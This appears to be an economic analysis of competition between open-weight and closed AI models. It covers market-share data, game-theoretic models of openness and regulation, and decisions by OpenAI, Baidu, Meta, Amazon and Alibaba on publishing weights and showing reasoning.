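Closed models have kept far more business than one would expect from price and benchmark scores alone. In Nagle and Yue's study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, yet closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

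Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to cheaper open ones that scored higher on benchmarks. They extrapolated from a marketplace with about 1% of the market and assumed that benchmark scores fully measure quality. Much of the $24.8 billion may therefore have paid for qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Customers may have spent some of the rest out of habit or because they didn't know about the alternatives.

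Taboga argues that most customers want a working service, of which the weights are only one part. A coding agent, for example, needs software that selects the relevant files, calls the model repeatedly, runs tests and handles errors. A research assistant needs an up-to-date search index. Economists call these complementary assets, because they make the model more valuable and a rival does not get them by downloading the weights. They raise V in the formula above.

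Moving to another model also takes work. A company may have connected its agent to dozens of internal systems, set permissions for each and tailored its instructions to one model. Most of the work of switching is done only once, so it deters customers less when the potential saving is large. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to Taboga.

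For banks, hospitals and public bodies, trust may matter more than price. They need a supplier that promises to protect their data and accepts legal liability if something goes wrong. Chinese developers face an additional obstacle, because Chinese law can require them to cooperate with the state's intelligence services. Customers can avoid part of this problem by running the models on another company's servers. Airbnb said it ran its Chinese models only through approved US-based providers (Gordon, 2026, *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*). This keeps the data away from the developer, but training may still have left hidden flaws in the model.

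K3's slowness also favoured the closed models, but not all open models were slow. GLM-5.2 generated 177 tokens a second, compared with Sol's 69. Moonshot's limited capacity was a more serious problem. It had paused new subscriptions by 20 July, a week before it planned to publish the weights, so other hosts could not yet serve the customers it turned away. Once the weights were out, hosts with enough chips could serve them.

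Taboga compares this with the spread of open-source software in the 1990s. Free programs reduced the profit in some products but did not wipe out commercial software companies. They also helped companies that sold related services, including Microsoft, which went from opposing the free operating system Linux to supporting it on its cloud. By analogy, Google or Amazon can earn money from AI even if models become cheap, but a company that sells little besides access to a model is more exposed to falling prices.

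### How far customers have switched

Traffic on OpenRouter has shifted heavily towards open models, but the timing does not closely match the release of either R1 or K3. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 64% of traffic in the week of R1's release and 62% a year later. By the week after K3's announcement, their share was 23%. Most of that fall probably came before K3, since the investor Tunguz put open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify in June 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that open models gained share until August 2025 and then lost share, partly to a popular closed coding model from xAI.

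Token shares also overstate the shift in spending. In Nagle and Yue's data, an open-model token cost about 16% as much as a closed one. If that ratio still held, open models with 69% of the tokens would receive about 26% of the spending.

OpenRouter's users are mostly software developers who can change models easily, but Ramp, a business payments company, has data on a broader group. Of its customers that buy AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, according to Nolan. Anthropic's share of business customers was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%, and both were still rising. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found no sign yet that open models had reduced spending on either company. These data exclude companies that run open models on their own hardware or use them through a general cloud account.

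Some large customers have moved some of their work from closed models to open-weight ones. Thomson Reuters replaced Claude with a model based on Alibaba's Qwen for reviewing documents. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers and has OpenAI as an investor, built a new model on K3 after years of adapting closed ones. Coinbase's chief executive said the company had halved its AI spending by getting more employees to use Kimi and GLM models.

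Customers are also choosing cheaper closed models. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Kharazian took this as a sign that few would pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet mostly replaced older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on the use of other companies' models.

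Nagle and Yue also estimated that without open models, those models' users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in 2025. That is a small amount for the whole market, because cheap closed models could have done much of the same work. But the estimate holds closed models' prices fixed. If the ceiling argument is right and open models keep those prices down, the true benefit is larger and extends to customers who never use an open model.

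How long this pressure lasts depends partly on who pays for training. Hosts can charge little because they don't have to recover that cost, but developers have to. Moonshot's request for a share of hosting revenue and DeepSeek's planned price increase are both ways to earn more from a model that others can copy. If developers stopped publishing new weights, the old ones would still limit prices for the work they do well, but would put less pressure on the price of the best closed models as those improved.

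## Two formal models of how open a developer chooses to be

A developer that publishes its weights lets other companies sell a model it paid to train, so it presumably expects to gain something else. Two papers use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, to work out when openness benefits a developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that expects a rival to arrive. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies one that faces a regulator's definition of "open source". Both treat openness as a single number that reflects factors such as access to weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, so a well-documented API counts as partly open.

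### Giving one product away to sell another

The simplest reason to publish a model is to sell something that goes with it. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, summarise a theory by the economist Leisten in which a developer does best by giving its model away if related services, such as hosting, are profitable enough and other people's applications increase demand for them. Suppose publishing costs a company L in lost profit from selling access, but brings N extra customers to its other services, each worth s in profit. Publishing pays if

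sN > L.

A company that would lose $100 million and earns $500 from each service customer therefore needs more than 200,000 extra customers to come out ahead. Alibaba is well placed to gain this way because it publishes Qwen models and charges customers to adapt and run them on its cloud. IBM does something similar with its Granite models.

L is usually larger for a better model, which may be why some companies give away only their weaker ones. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) lists major open models up to August 2025. By then, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had opened leading models, while Google and OpenAI had opened lightweight versions of theirs and xAI had opened an old one.

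A developer may also improve its next model by learning from what others build on the current one. Jamison and Yu tried to measure how much this matters, using Hugging Face data on models and their adoption. In their preliminary estimates, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, future gains cover the rest, as more outside developers lead to better models, which attract more developers.

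But they did not observe those future gains. They set the costs of openness to fit developers' actual choices, then calculated how much developers must value the future if those choices were optimal. A company that published a model for prestige, under political pressure or by mistake would therefore look as if it expected large future profits.

### An incumbent that expects a rival

Xu and colleagues ask how a developer should choose its openness and price together. Their game has an incumbent developer, a rival developer and a deployer, which builds a product on one of the developers' models. The game lasts two periods, and the rival's model is available only in the second.

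In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or a low fee w for each unit of use, and an openness level x between 0 and a maximum m. The deployer then decides how much effort Q to put into adapting the model. Each unit of effort brings one unit of use, for which the deployer earns v and pays w. Its profit is

(v − w)Q − cQ² ÷ (1 + x),

where c sets the cost of adaptation. Openness reduces this cost because good documentation, tools and access to the weights make the model easier to adapt. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives the deployer's best choice:

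Q₁ = (1 + x)(v − w) ÷ 2c.

A lower fee or a more open model therefore leads to more adaptation and more use.

In the second period, the rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee. If the deployer switches, its adaptation cost is

cQ² ÷ [(1 + x)(1 + m)].

The incumbent's earlier openness, x, appears here because some of what it published also helps the deployer adapt the rival's model. For example, a company can often reuse training software and test procedures that it first used with another model. If the deployer stays, its cost is

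cQ² ÷ [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + m)].

k measures how much the deployer learns from using the incumbent's model, such as where it fails and which instructions work best. In the basic version of the game, none of this experience helps the deployer use the rival's model.

Both developers choose maximum openness in the second period, because there is no later rival to worry about. The incumbent also has to match the rival's low fee if it wants to keep the deployer. The two costs then differ only in the terms kQ₁ and x, and the deployer stays if

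kQ₁ ≥ x.

In other words, it stays if its own experience is worth at least as much as the incumbent's published material is worth to someone using the rival's model. Substituting the expression for Q₁ gives the highest openness at which the incumbent can keep its customer:

x ≤ k(v − w) ÷ [2c − k(v − w)].

This limit is higher when the first-period fee is low, because a cheaper model gets more use and the deployer gains more experience with it.

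### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

More openness increases use, so the incumbent would limit it only to keep the customer. That leaves three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, the incumbent charges the high fee, opens the model fully and lets the customer leave in the second period. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the customer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which lets it keep the customer with a more open model than under Defend.

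The best choice depends on k. In the main example that Xu and colleagues use, v is 5, c is 1, the two fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness is 1.5 (openness in this game does not stop at 1). The incumbent's profit over both periods is then:

| Strength of learning, k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 (Harvest) |
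| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 (Defend) |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 (Dominate) |

When k is 0.10, the deployer gains so little from experience that the incumbent could keep it only with an almost closed model. The incumbent earns more by selling 3.125 units at 2.5 each and then losing the deployer. When k is 0.20, the second-period revenue is worth protecting, so the incumbent restricts openness. When k is 0.25, a low first-period fee is worthwhile because it builds enough experience to keep the deployer even with a fairly open model. The incumbent sells 18 units over the two periods at 0.5 each.

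Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. It drops from 1.5 to 0.32 when k reaches 0.192, climbs slowly to 0.42, jumps to 1.14 when k passes 0.237, and then approaches 1.5 again. The game covers k only up to 0.267, where the incumbent could keep its customer even with a fully open model. With other fees or costs, one or two of the strategies may never be best.

So a developer may be very open because it has given up on keeping its customers, or because it is confident that they will stay. Its fee would help to distinguish between these explanations.

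### The openness trap

A government rule requiring the incumbent to be fully open from the start changes nothing if the incumbent would have chosen Harvest. If the incumbent would have chosen Defend, the fees stay the same and the model becomes easier to adapt. This raises total welfare, defined as the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to consumers.

If the incumbent would have chosen Dominate, the requirement can do harm. A fully open incumbent can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge a low first-period fee and raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. When k is 0.26, the deployer's first-period effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13, even though the model is more open. Its second-period effort rises from 13.55 to 14.06 because the rival's model is now easier to adapt. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, a net loss of about 3%. Xu and colleagues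 call this an openness trap.

The trap seems fragile. In the main example, it appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267. It also requires the deployer's experience with one model to be almost useless for adapting another. Xu and colleagues extend the game so that this experience also reduces the cost of adapting the rival's model, with its own learning coefficient. The trap disappears once that coefficient exceeds about 0.0048, less than 2% of k. Above about 0.018, the incumbent never chooses Dominate.

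In practice, experience probably carries over more than that. A company that has learned to test one language model and connect it to its own data will know a good deal about doing so with another. The trap also disappears in this example if published material is less than two-thirds as useful for adapting the rival's model as the basic game assumes.

Nobody has measured k for real companies. Xu and colleagues suggest giving similar teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing what it costs them to adapt that model and a rival's to new tasks. Until someone does this, the trap is a reason to watch how prices respond to a disclosure rule, but only a weak reason to oppose one. Real rules also differ from the game's full openness. Some require developers to give documents only to regulators, which would not help a rival's customers.

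A subsidy can backfire in a similar way. In a second example, the low fee is 0.8 and the government pays the deployer 0.5 for each unit of use. The subsidy increases use, which makes the high fee more attractive to the incumbent. For k between about 0.180 and 0.187, the incumbent switches from Dominate to Defend, raises its fee to 2.5 and makes its model less open. The deployer then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, compared with 0.8 without it. At lower values of k, a subsidy can instead move the incumbent from Defend to Harvest. Both developers, the deployer and consumers are then better off, not counting the cost to the government.

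A merger between the incumbent and the deployer removes the fee between them, so the merged company adapts the model more. But if the company must keep using its own model, it cannot switch to a rival model that would be cheaper to adapt. The merger raises welfare when learning is strong and can lower it when learning is weak.

### A developer that faces a regulator

Qiu and colleagues include a regulator instead of a rival. A generalist developer has a model with performance α₀, which a specialist will adapt for a particular field. The two companies first bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue. The generalist then chooses an openness level ω between 0 and 1, and the specialist improves the model to performance α₁. The improved model earns revenue equal to α₁.

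The regulator sets a threshold θ and a penalty p. If ω is below θ, the generalist pays p, which represents the cost of legal duties from which an open-source model would be exempt, as under the EU's AI Act. The generalist's payoff is

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − hα₁(1 − ω) − p,

with p applying only below the threshold. The specialist's payoff is

[1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)² ÷ ω − hα₁ω.

As the model becomes more open, the generalist earns less from its share δ and more from reputation, which ε measures. It also pays α₀ω to document the model and make it safe to release. The cost of running the model, the constant h, moves from the generalist to the specialist as openness rises. The specialist's cost of improving the model, (α₁ − α₀)² ÷ ω, grows with the square of the improvement and becomes very large when the model is almost closed.

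The specialist chooses α₁ to maximise its payoff. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − δ(1 − ω) − hω − 2(α₁ − α₀) ÷ ω = 0,

and therefore

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − hω] ÷ 2.

For example, if α₀ = 1, ω = 0.5, δ = 0.4 and h = 0.1, then the expression in square brackets is 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.75, and α₁ = 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 ÷ 2 = 1.1875. The specialist improves the model by almost 19%.

It takes part as long as the expression in square brackets is not negative, which is always true when h is at most 1. Qiu and colleagues also write this condition as ω ≤ (1 − δ) ÷ (h − δ), but that form is wrong when δ is larger than h, as it is in this example.

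### Why strong models stay closed in this game

The specialist's improvement does not depend on how good the model was to begin with. In the example, it is 0.1875 whether α₀ is 1 or 10. But the revenue the generalist gives up by opening the model and the cost of preparing it for release both grow with α₀. The developer of a strong model therefore gains about as much from openness as the developer of a weak one, but openness costs it much more.

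Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is fixed at 0.4 and there is no penalty. If α₀ is 0.1, the generalist earns 0.03 with a closed model and about 0.01 with openness of 0.5, a small drop. With the same openness, it makes a net loss of 0.26 if α₀ is 1 and 2.96 if α₀ is 10, compared with earnings of 0.30 and 3.00 from a closed model. Qiu and colleagues found the same tendency when they let the companies bargain over δ. Developers of weak models often chose partial or full openness, while developers of strong ones mostly stayed closed. Jamison and Yu cite separate empirical work by Habibi, who found that the incentive to open a model may weaken as its quality approaches the frontier.

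Qiu and colleagues compare their result with benchmark scores, on which closed models have usually led open ones by several months. The scores fit the result but support it only weakly, because companies with more money may both be able to build better models and have more revenue to protect. The comparison also counts Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as closed, although Foster lists it among the open models.

The history of open releases is a bigger problem for this prediction. The game has no competitors, so it measures performance on an absolute scale, and developers should become less willing to publish models as they improve. Yet Moonshot published Kimi K3, which was far stronger than any closed model of 2023. A developer's willingness to publish probably depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives customers already have. K3 still trailed the best closed models, so Moonshot had less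 revenue to lose by publishing it than the developers of those models would have had by publishing theirs.

### What a threshold and a penalty can do

A penalty changes the generalist's choice only if it costs more than opening the model. Qiu and colleagues put the break-even penalty at

p* = θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − h)α₁].

A higher threshold or a stronger model therefore requires a larger penalty. With a threshold of 0.5 and the numbers above, p* is 0.62 when α₀ is 1. This slightly overstates the break-even penalty, because the formula for p* assumes that the specialist would improve a closed model as much as an open one. If a closed model stays at α₀, as the specialist's own formula implies, the break-even penalty is 0.56 when α₀ is 1 and 5.96 when α₀ is 10.

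If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed. Both companies may end up worse off because they also renegotiate their shares. If both the penalty and the threshold are too high, the generalist may withdraw the model. In the example with α₀ = 1, a closed model earns 0.30 before the penalty and a half-open one loses money, so any penalty above 0.30 would make the generalist withdraw unless the specialist agreed to a smaller share.

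Regulation can also help both companies when the original model is weak. In one simulation with α₀ = 0.1 and no regulation, the generalist keeps its model closed and each company earns about 0.048. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the generalist opens the model to 0.6, and the specialist raises its performance from about 0.10 to 0.27. The generalist then earns 0.058 and the specialist 0.109.

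The companies could not have reached this result by themselves. It requires the specialist to promise the generalist 97% of the revenue from the part of the model that remains closed. Without a penalty, the generalist would accept that share, then close the model and earn 0.092. The penalty reduces those earnings to 0.042, so the generalist does better by opening the model, and the specialist can safely offer the deal.

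For a stronger model, regulation can still increase openness and help the specialist, but only by making the generalist worse off. A fixed penalty would therefore have the least effect on the models that regulators probably care about most. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the penalty depend on performance.

### Reacting to a rival's release

Neither game was built to explain how a laboratory reacts when a rival publishes a strong model. Xu and colleagues come closer, but their incumbent knows from the start that the rival is coming and chooses its openness beforehand. If the incumbent wants to keep its customer once the rival is on the market, it charges the low fee and opens its model fully. The low fee fits the price cuts that followed K3, though those cuts had other possible causes. The full openness is much less informative because it results from the game ending after two periods.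 A real incumbent would expect more rivals and might keep restricting access.

The game is more useful for studying how a developer prepares for competition. In one extension, the rival must pay to enter the market. If this cost is low, the results are similar to those above. At intermediate costs (between about 2.8 and 7.0 in the main example), the incumbent limits what it publishes just enough to make entry unprofitable, then charges the high fee in both periods when k is low. Forcing it to be fully open would let the rival in and raise welfare, even after counting the cost of entry. Whether an openness rule helps or harms can therefore depend on whether it brings in a new competitor.

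Closing a model may protect a real incumbent less than this suggests. In the game, the rival's model gets easier to adapt only through what the incumbent publishes, but a real rival can also distill a closed model through its API.

Xu and colleagues also assume that the deployer buys access from the developer, and leave out other hosts and customers who run the model themselves. But once the weights are public, those alternatives limit what the developer can charge. Harvest, with its high fee and full openness, would be hard to sustain unless the developer's own service was much better or its licence gave it a share of other hosts' revenue. The results apply more easily to a company deciding how much documentation and access to provide with a closed model than to one deciding whether to publish its weights.

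In the game by Qiu and colleagues, a rival's release could matter only through its effect on revenue. If the specialist could get a similar model free, it would presumably insist on a smaller δ. The generalist would then lose less by opening its model, but neither opening it nor keeping it closed might cover its costs.

A rival's open release also has an ambiguous effect on the simple condition for giving a model away, sN > L. It reduces L, because customers will pay less for access to a similar closed model, but it may reduce N too, because people who wanted a free model already have one. A company with a large cloud business might still gain enough customers to make publishing worthwhile, while one that sells little besides access might do better to stay closed and improve its model.

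Real laboratories also watch several competitors at once. One might publish because it expects another to do so first, or hold back hoping others will too. Neither game allows for this, since one has a single rival and the other has none. Governments appear only as regulators or sources of subsidies, and do not compete with one another or treat a model as a national asset. Qiu and colleagues count safety work as a cost of release, but neither game includes the harm that misuse might do to outsiders. An openness rule that raises welfare in these calculations could still be a bad idea for a dangerous model.

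Xu and colleagues do include a form of irreversibility, because their incumbent cannot become less open in the second period. This never affects the result, since the incumbent wants to be fully open by then anyway. Real developers can regret a release if they discover a dangerous ability or a competitor uses their work to overtake them. A developer that expects to learn more about such risks soon has a reason to wait, because a release is permanent. The games leave out this reason because nobody in them learns anything unexpected after a release.

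## What rivals published and withheld afterwards

After R1, several companies that had kept their models closed began to publish weights. In 2026, Meta and Alibaba, two of the best-known publishers of open models, withheld the weights of their strongest models. The companies' explanations and the dates of their plans help show which of these decisions were influenced by a rival's release.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

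On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about publishing weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the remark to the "DeepSeek shock" in its headline. Willison (2025) reproduced the full reply, in which Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that the matter was not its highest priority.

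Within two months, releasing an open-weight model had become more urgent for OpenAI. On 31 March Altman announced that the company would release an open-weight reasoning model "in the coming months". According to VentureBeat, he said OpenAI had long been thinking about this but had put other things first. OpenAI planned to publish the model by the end of June. The Decoder reported that Altman postponed it because the research team had made unexpected progress. He later postponed it again for safety tests, and the two gpt-oss models came out on 5 August.

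By Altman's account, the idea was older than R1. R1 probably made it more pressing, since Altman also admitted in January that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead. For *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day*, Goldman (2025) spoke to people in the industry who saw other reasons. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks pointed to customers that OpenAI's existing models could not serve, such as a bank that won't send its data to an outside cloud or a manufacturer whose machines have no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, said an open model would let OpenAI handle a customer's whole project, including any part that had to run on the customer's own computers. OpenAI was also competing with Meta for developers' attention. Altman promised not to copy a clause in Meta's Llama licence that excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users.

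OpenAI had earlier said it could not release open models partly because Chinese companies would use them to improve their own. R1 weakened that argument for models no better than R1, because Chinese developers already had a model that good. OpenAI kept the argument for stronger models. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in March that open models would spread "democratic AI" while closed ones protected America's strategic advantage.

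OpenAI designed gpt-oss to fit this division. The larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia chip and the smaller one on a laptop. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) cited the analyst Dylan Patel's view that OpenAI had built them only from publicly known components so that the weights would not reveal the techniques behind its best models. OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model, two days after gpt-oss. Altman praised the idea of an open AI stack "created in the United States, based on democratic values", but OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese open models on benchmarks.

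### Reasoning that users could read

R1 affected another OpenAI decision much sooner. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models showed users only a high-level overview of their intermediate steps, or chain of thought (CoT). TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says this made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts. OpenAI hid the full CoT to keep rivals from using it, whereas DeepSeek let anyone read R1's full CoT.

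On 6 February 2025, 17 days after R1's release, OpenAI began to show a more detailed but still edited version of o3-mini's reasoning. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that "these aren't the raw CoTs but it's a big step closer", in a post that Mezha.Media (2025) quoted. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had explained the compromise during the Reddit session, saying that showing everything would help competitors distill the model but that users wanted to see more.

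The timing is better evidence of a reaction to R1 for this change to the display than for a new model, because a company can change what its website shows within days, without training anything. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December 2024, so its launch on 31 January was not a reaction to R1. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Seems to Be Low Key Panicking*, also relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI executives planned to show more reasoning steps, as DeepSeek did. OpenAI already knew that people liked to watch a model reason. Brown recalled that this was usually what impressed the people OpenAI briefed before it released o1-preview. OpenAI still hid the reasoning, and decided to show more of it only after a competitor had shown its own.

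### Baidu and other Chinese companies

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, changed its position the most. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would open its Ernie models from 30 June, and Li told analysts that DeepSeek had shown the company how much publishing its best models could help adoption. Baidu (2025) later confirmed that in June it had released ten Ernie 4.5 models, which it called its most advanced family.

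Li's explanation is direct evidence that R1 influenced Baidu, but Baidu was also falling behind competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that Baidu was the first large Chinese technology company to launch a chatbot like ChatGPT, and that chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot later overtook it. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models were better known among developers than Baidu's. In March 2025 Baidu made its chatbot free, earlier than planned, and it added R1 to its search engine. Baidu therefore had few paying customers to lose by publishing its models.

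Other Chinese companies also released more open models. Moonshot had mostly kept its models closed until it released Kimi K2 in July 2025. According to Hugging Face, Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent published eight to nine times as many as before. These counts exaggerate the change, since a company may upload one model in several sizes and formats. Baidu's ten Ernie 4.5 models could account for a good part of its total.

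R1 gave these companies a method as well as an example, because DeepSeek described how it had trained the model. The MIT licence also let others build on the weights. Hugging Face says that many teams could then add strong reasoning to their own products without training a large model from scratch. It also says that R1 led Chinese managers to ask how to build such models well, rather than whether they could build them at all. Hugging Face gains from more uploads, but its numbers are at least consistent with this account.

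Chinese developers also had reasons to publish that did not depend on R1. In a November 2025 interview that Uren quotes, Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said the company needed to be open at that stage for people to use its models. It also wanted to contribute to research and gain acceptance abroad. Foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers can run the weights elsewhere. Z.ai and Alibaba were both publishing models before R1, probably for similar reasons. R1's influence is therefore easiest to see in companies that had been closed, above all Baidu.

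### American open models in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, American developers were trying to catch up in open models. Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and the start-up Reflection AI announced its first model, Beam, the same week. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without these two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The two models cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half, though Muse Spark Open still trailed K3.

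Lambert observes that Western open-weight models attract far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, even when the Chinese ones come out first. An American developer can therefore gain from publishing a model that is several months behind. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also gave a political reason for publishing. He expects open models to dominate and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

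Meta announced its plan to publish open models before K3 came out. When it launched the first Muse model in April 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the family would include new open-source models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported. In August Meta published Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion weights. Wang said at the time that the company was preparing to open Muse Spark 1.2, and Lambert thinks that Muse Spark Open is that model with extra safety training. K3 may still have affected the date or which model Meta chose.

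Amazon's Ergo looks more like a response to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) says Amazon was pitching it to businesses that wanted an American alternative. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo's speed and cost with those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Amazon's private coding test, Ergo completed 65.4% of tasks and took 14.3 minutes per task, while K3.1 Pro completed 58.6% and took 21.7 minutes. K3.1 Pro did better on several public tests, including the coding test DeepSWE, where it scored 77.9% to Ergo's 74.2%. In the same announcement, Amazon said it released the weights because customers wanted control over where a model ran and how they adapted it.

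Amazon began work on Ergo before K3 appeared. According to *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026), building the training infrastructure took 11 months, so the project must have started by about January 2026. A few days before K3's announcement, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that customers were shifting from large, expensive models to cheaper open-source ones. The Kimi models certainly influenced how Amazon sold Ergo, but it is unclear whether they influenced the decision to publish its weights, which Amazon could have made at any point before the launch.

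Amazon had commercial reasons to open it in any case. It had not released a new Nova model for a year, and Peter DeSantis, the head of AI at its cloud business, acknowledged that customers were asking awkward questions. Amazon therefore gave up little revenue from selling access to a leading model of its own. It could gain customers for its cloud and for its Trainium chips, on which Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second. In the condition sN > L, L was small and both s and N could be large.

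Amazon and Meta also restricted commercial use of their models. A company needs a separate agreement with Amazon to sell access to Ergo if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Lambert says the licence for Meta's Muse Spark Open requires an agreement from companies that use the model in their products and make more than $20 million a month. The licence also covers the model's outputs, so it is uncertain whether developers can safely train other models on them. DeepSeek's licence for R1 had none of these conditions.

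### Meta and Alibaba keep their best models

Meta first responded to R1 by studying it, reportedly setting up four "war rooms" of engineers, according to Goldman's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta hoped to use some of DeepSeek's advances. Meta kept publishing weights, releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

Llama 4 was a failure, and Meta later admitted that it had obtained some of the model's benchmark scores with special versions that it never released. In June 2025 the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to rebuild its AI work. The first result was Muse Spark, which Meta launched on 8 April 2026 without publishing the weights. Kahn (2026) noted in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the model was even less accessible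 than rivals' closed models, because only selected partners could use it through an API. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

Zuckerberg had prepared for this change in July 2025, when he wrote that very capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as closed products on 12 October 2026. Three days later, Wang cited both safety and capabilities in saying that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", according to *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026).

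Safety was part of the reason Meta gave. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model had additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. "Capabilities" is harder to interpret, because a more capable model is both more dangerous in the wrong hands and worth more to the company that owns it. Meta did not sell access to its Llama models as a main business, but by October 2026 it was offering Muse models through its own API, so it had more to lose if other hosts could sell its best model.

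Constantin and Kitson both connect the decision to the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. This would give Meta a reason to open a weaker model and keep a stronger one closed. But Muse Spark Open may not qualify, because the exemption is only for free and open models and the model's licence restricts commercial use. Glimmer, which Meta released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, is more likely to qualify.

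Some reports also found a contradiction in Meta's position, because Zuckerberg had said in September that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. He seems to have been objecting to companies that keep a model for internal use. A developer can avoid that by selling access, so the remark doesn't commit Meta to publishing weights.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026, also without publishing the weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* reported that the company claimed the model performed as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. About a month earlier, according to Constantin, Alibaba's chairman had told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence. That statement is compatible with withholding Qwen4-Max if Alibaba means to open most of its models and sell the best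 one. The company had also kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private in 2025.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks before Qwen4-Max appeared, but Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Its motive was most likely commercial. Alibaba's smaller open models already bring developers to its cloud, and customers who want the strongest model have to buy it from Alibaba. Keeping the model closed also makes it easier to recover the cost of training. Chinese officials were considering export limits on open-weight models that year, which might also have made a company as large as Alibaba cautious.

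### Defending a closed model against distillation

Publishing a model's weights makes the model much easier to distill, because anyone with a copy can generate unlimited examples, including the full reasoning, and the developer has no account to close. Developers who fear distillation therefore have a reason to withhold weights, as well as to control who uses their API and what those users see.

A model's reasoning is valuable to a competitor because it contains much more information than the answer alone. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, a student model trained only on that number learns very little about the solution. If the student also trains on the 3,000 tokens of reasoning that led to the number, it can learn to predict each of them, including the points where the teacher model checked its work or abandoned a bad approach.

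DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how much distillation can help. The company fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with R1. One of them, based on an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, it solved 47%. More reinforcement learning might have narrowed the difference, but distillation gave a better result with less computing.

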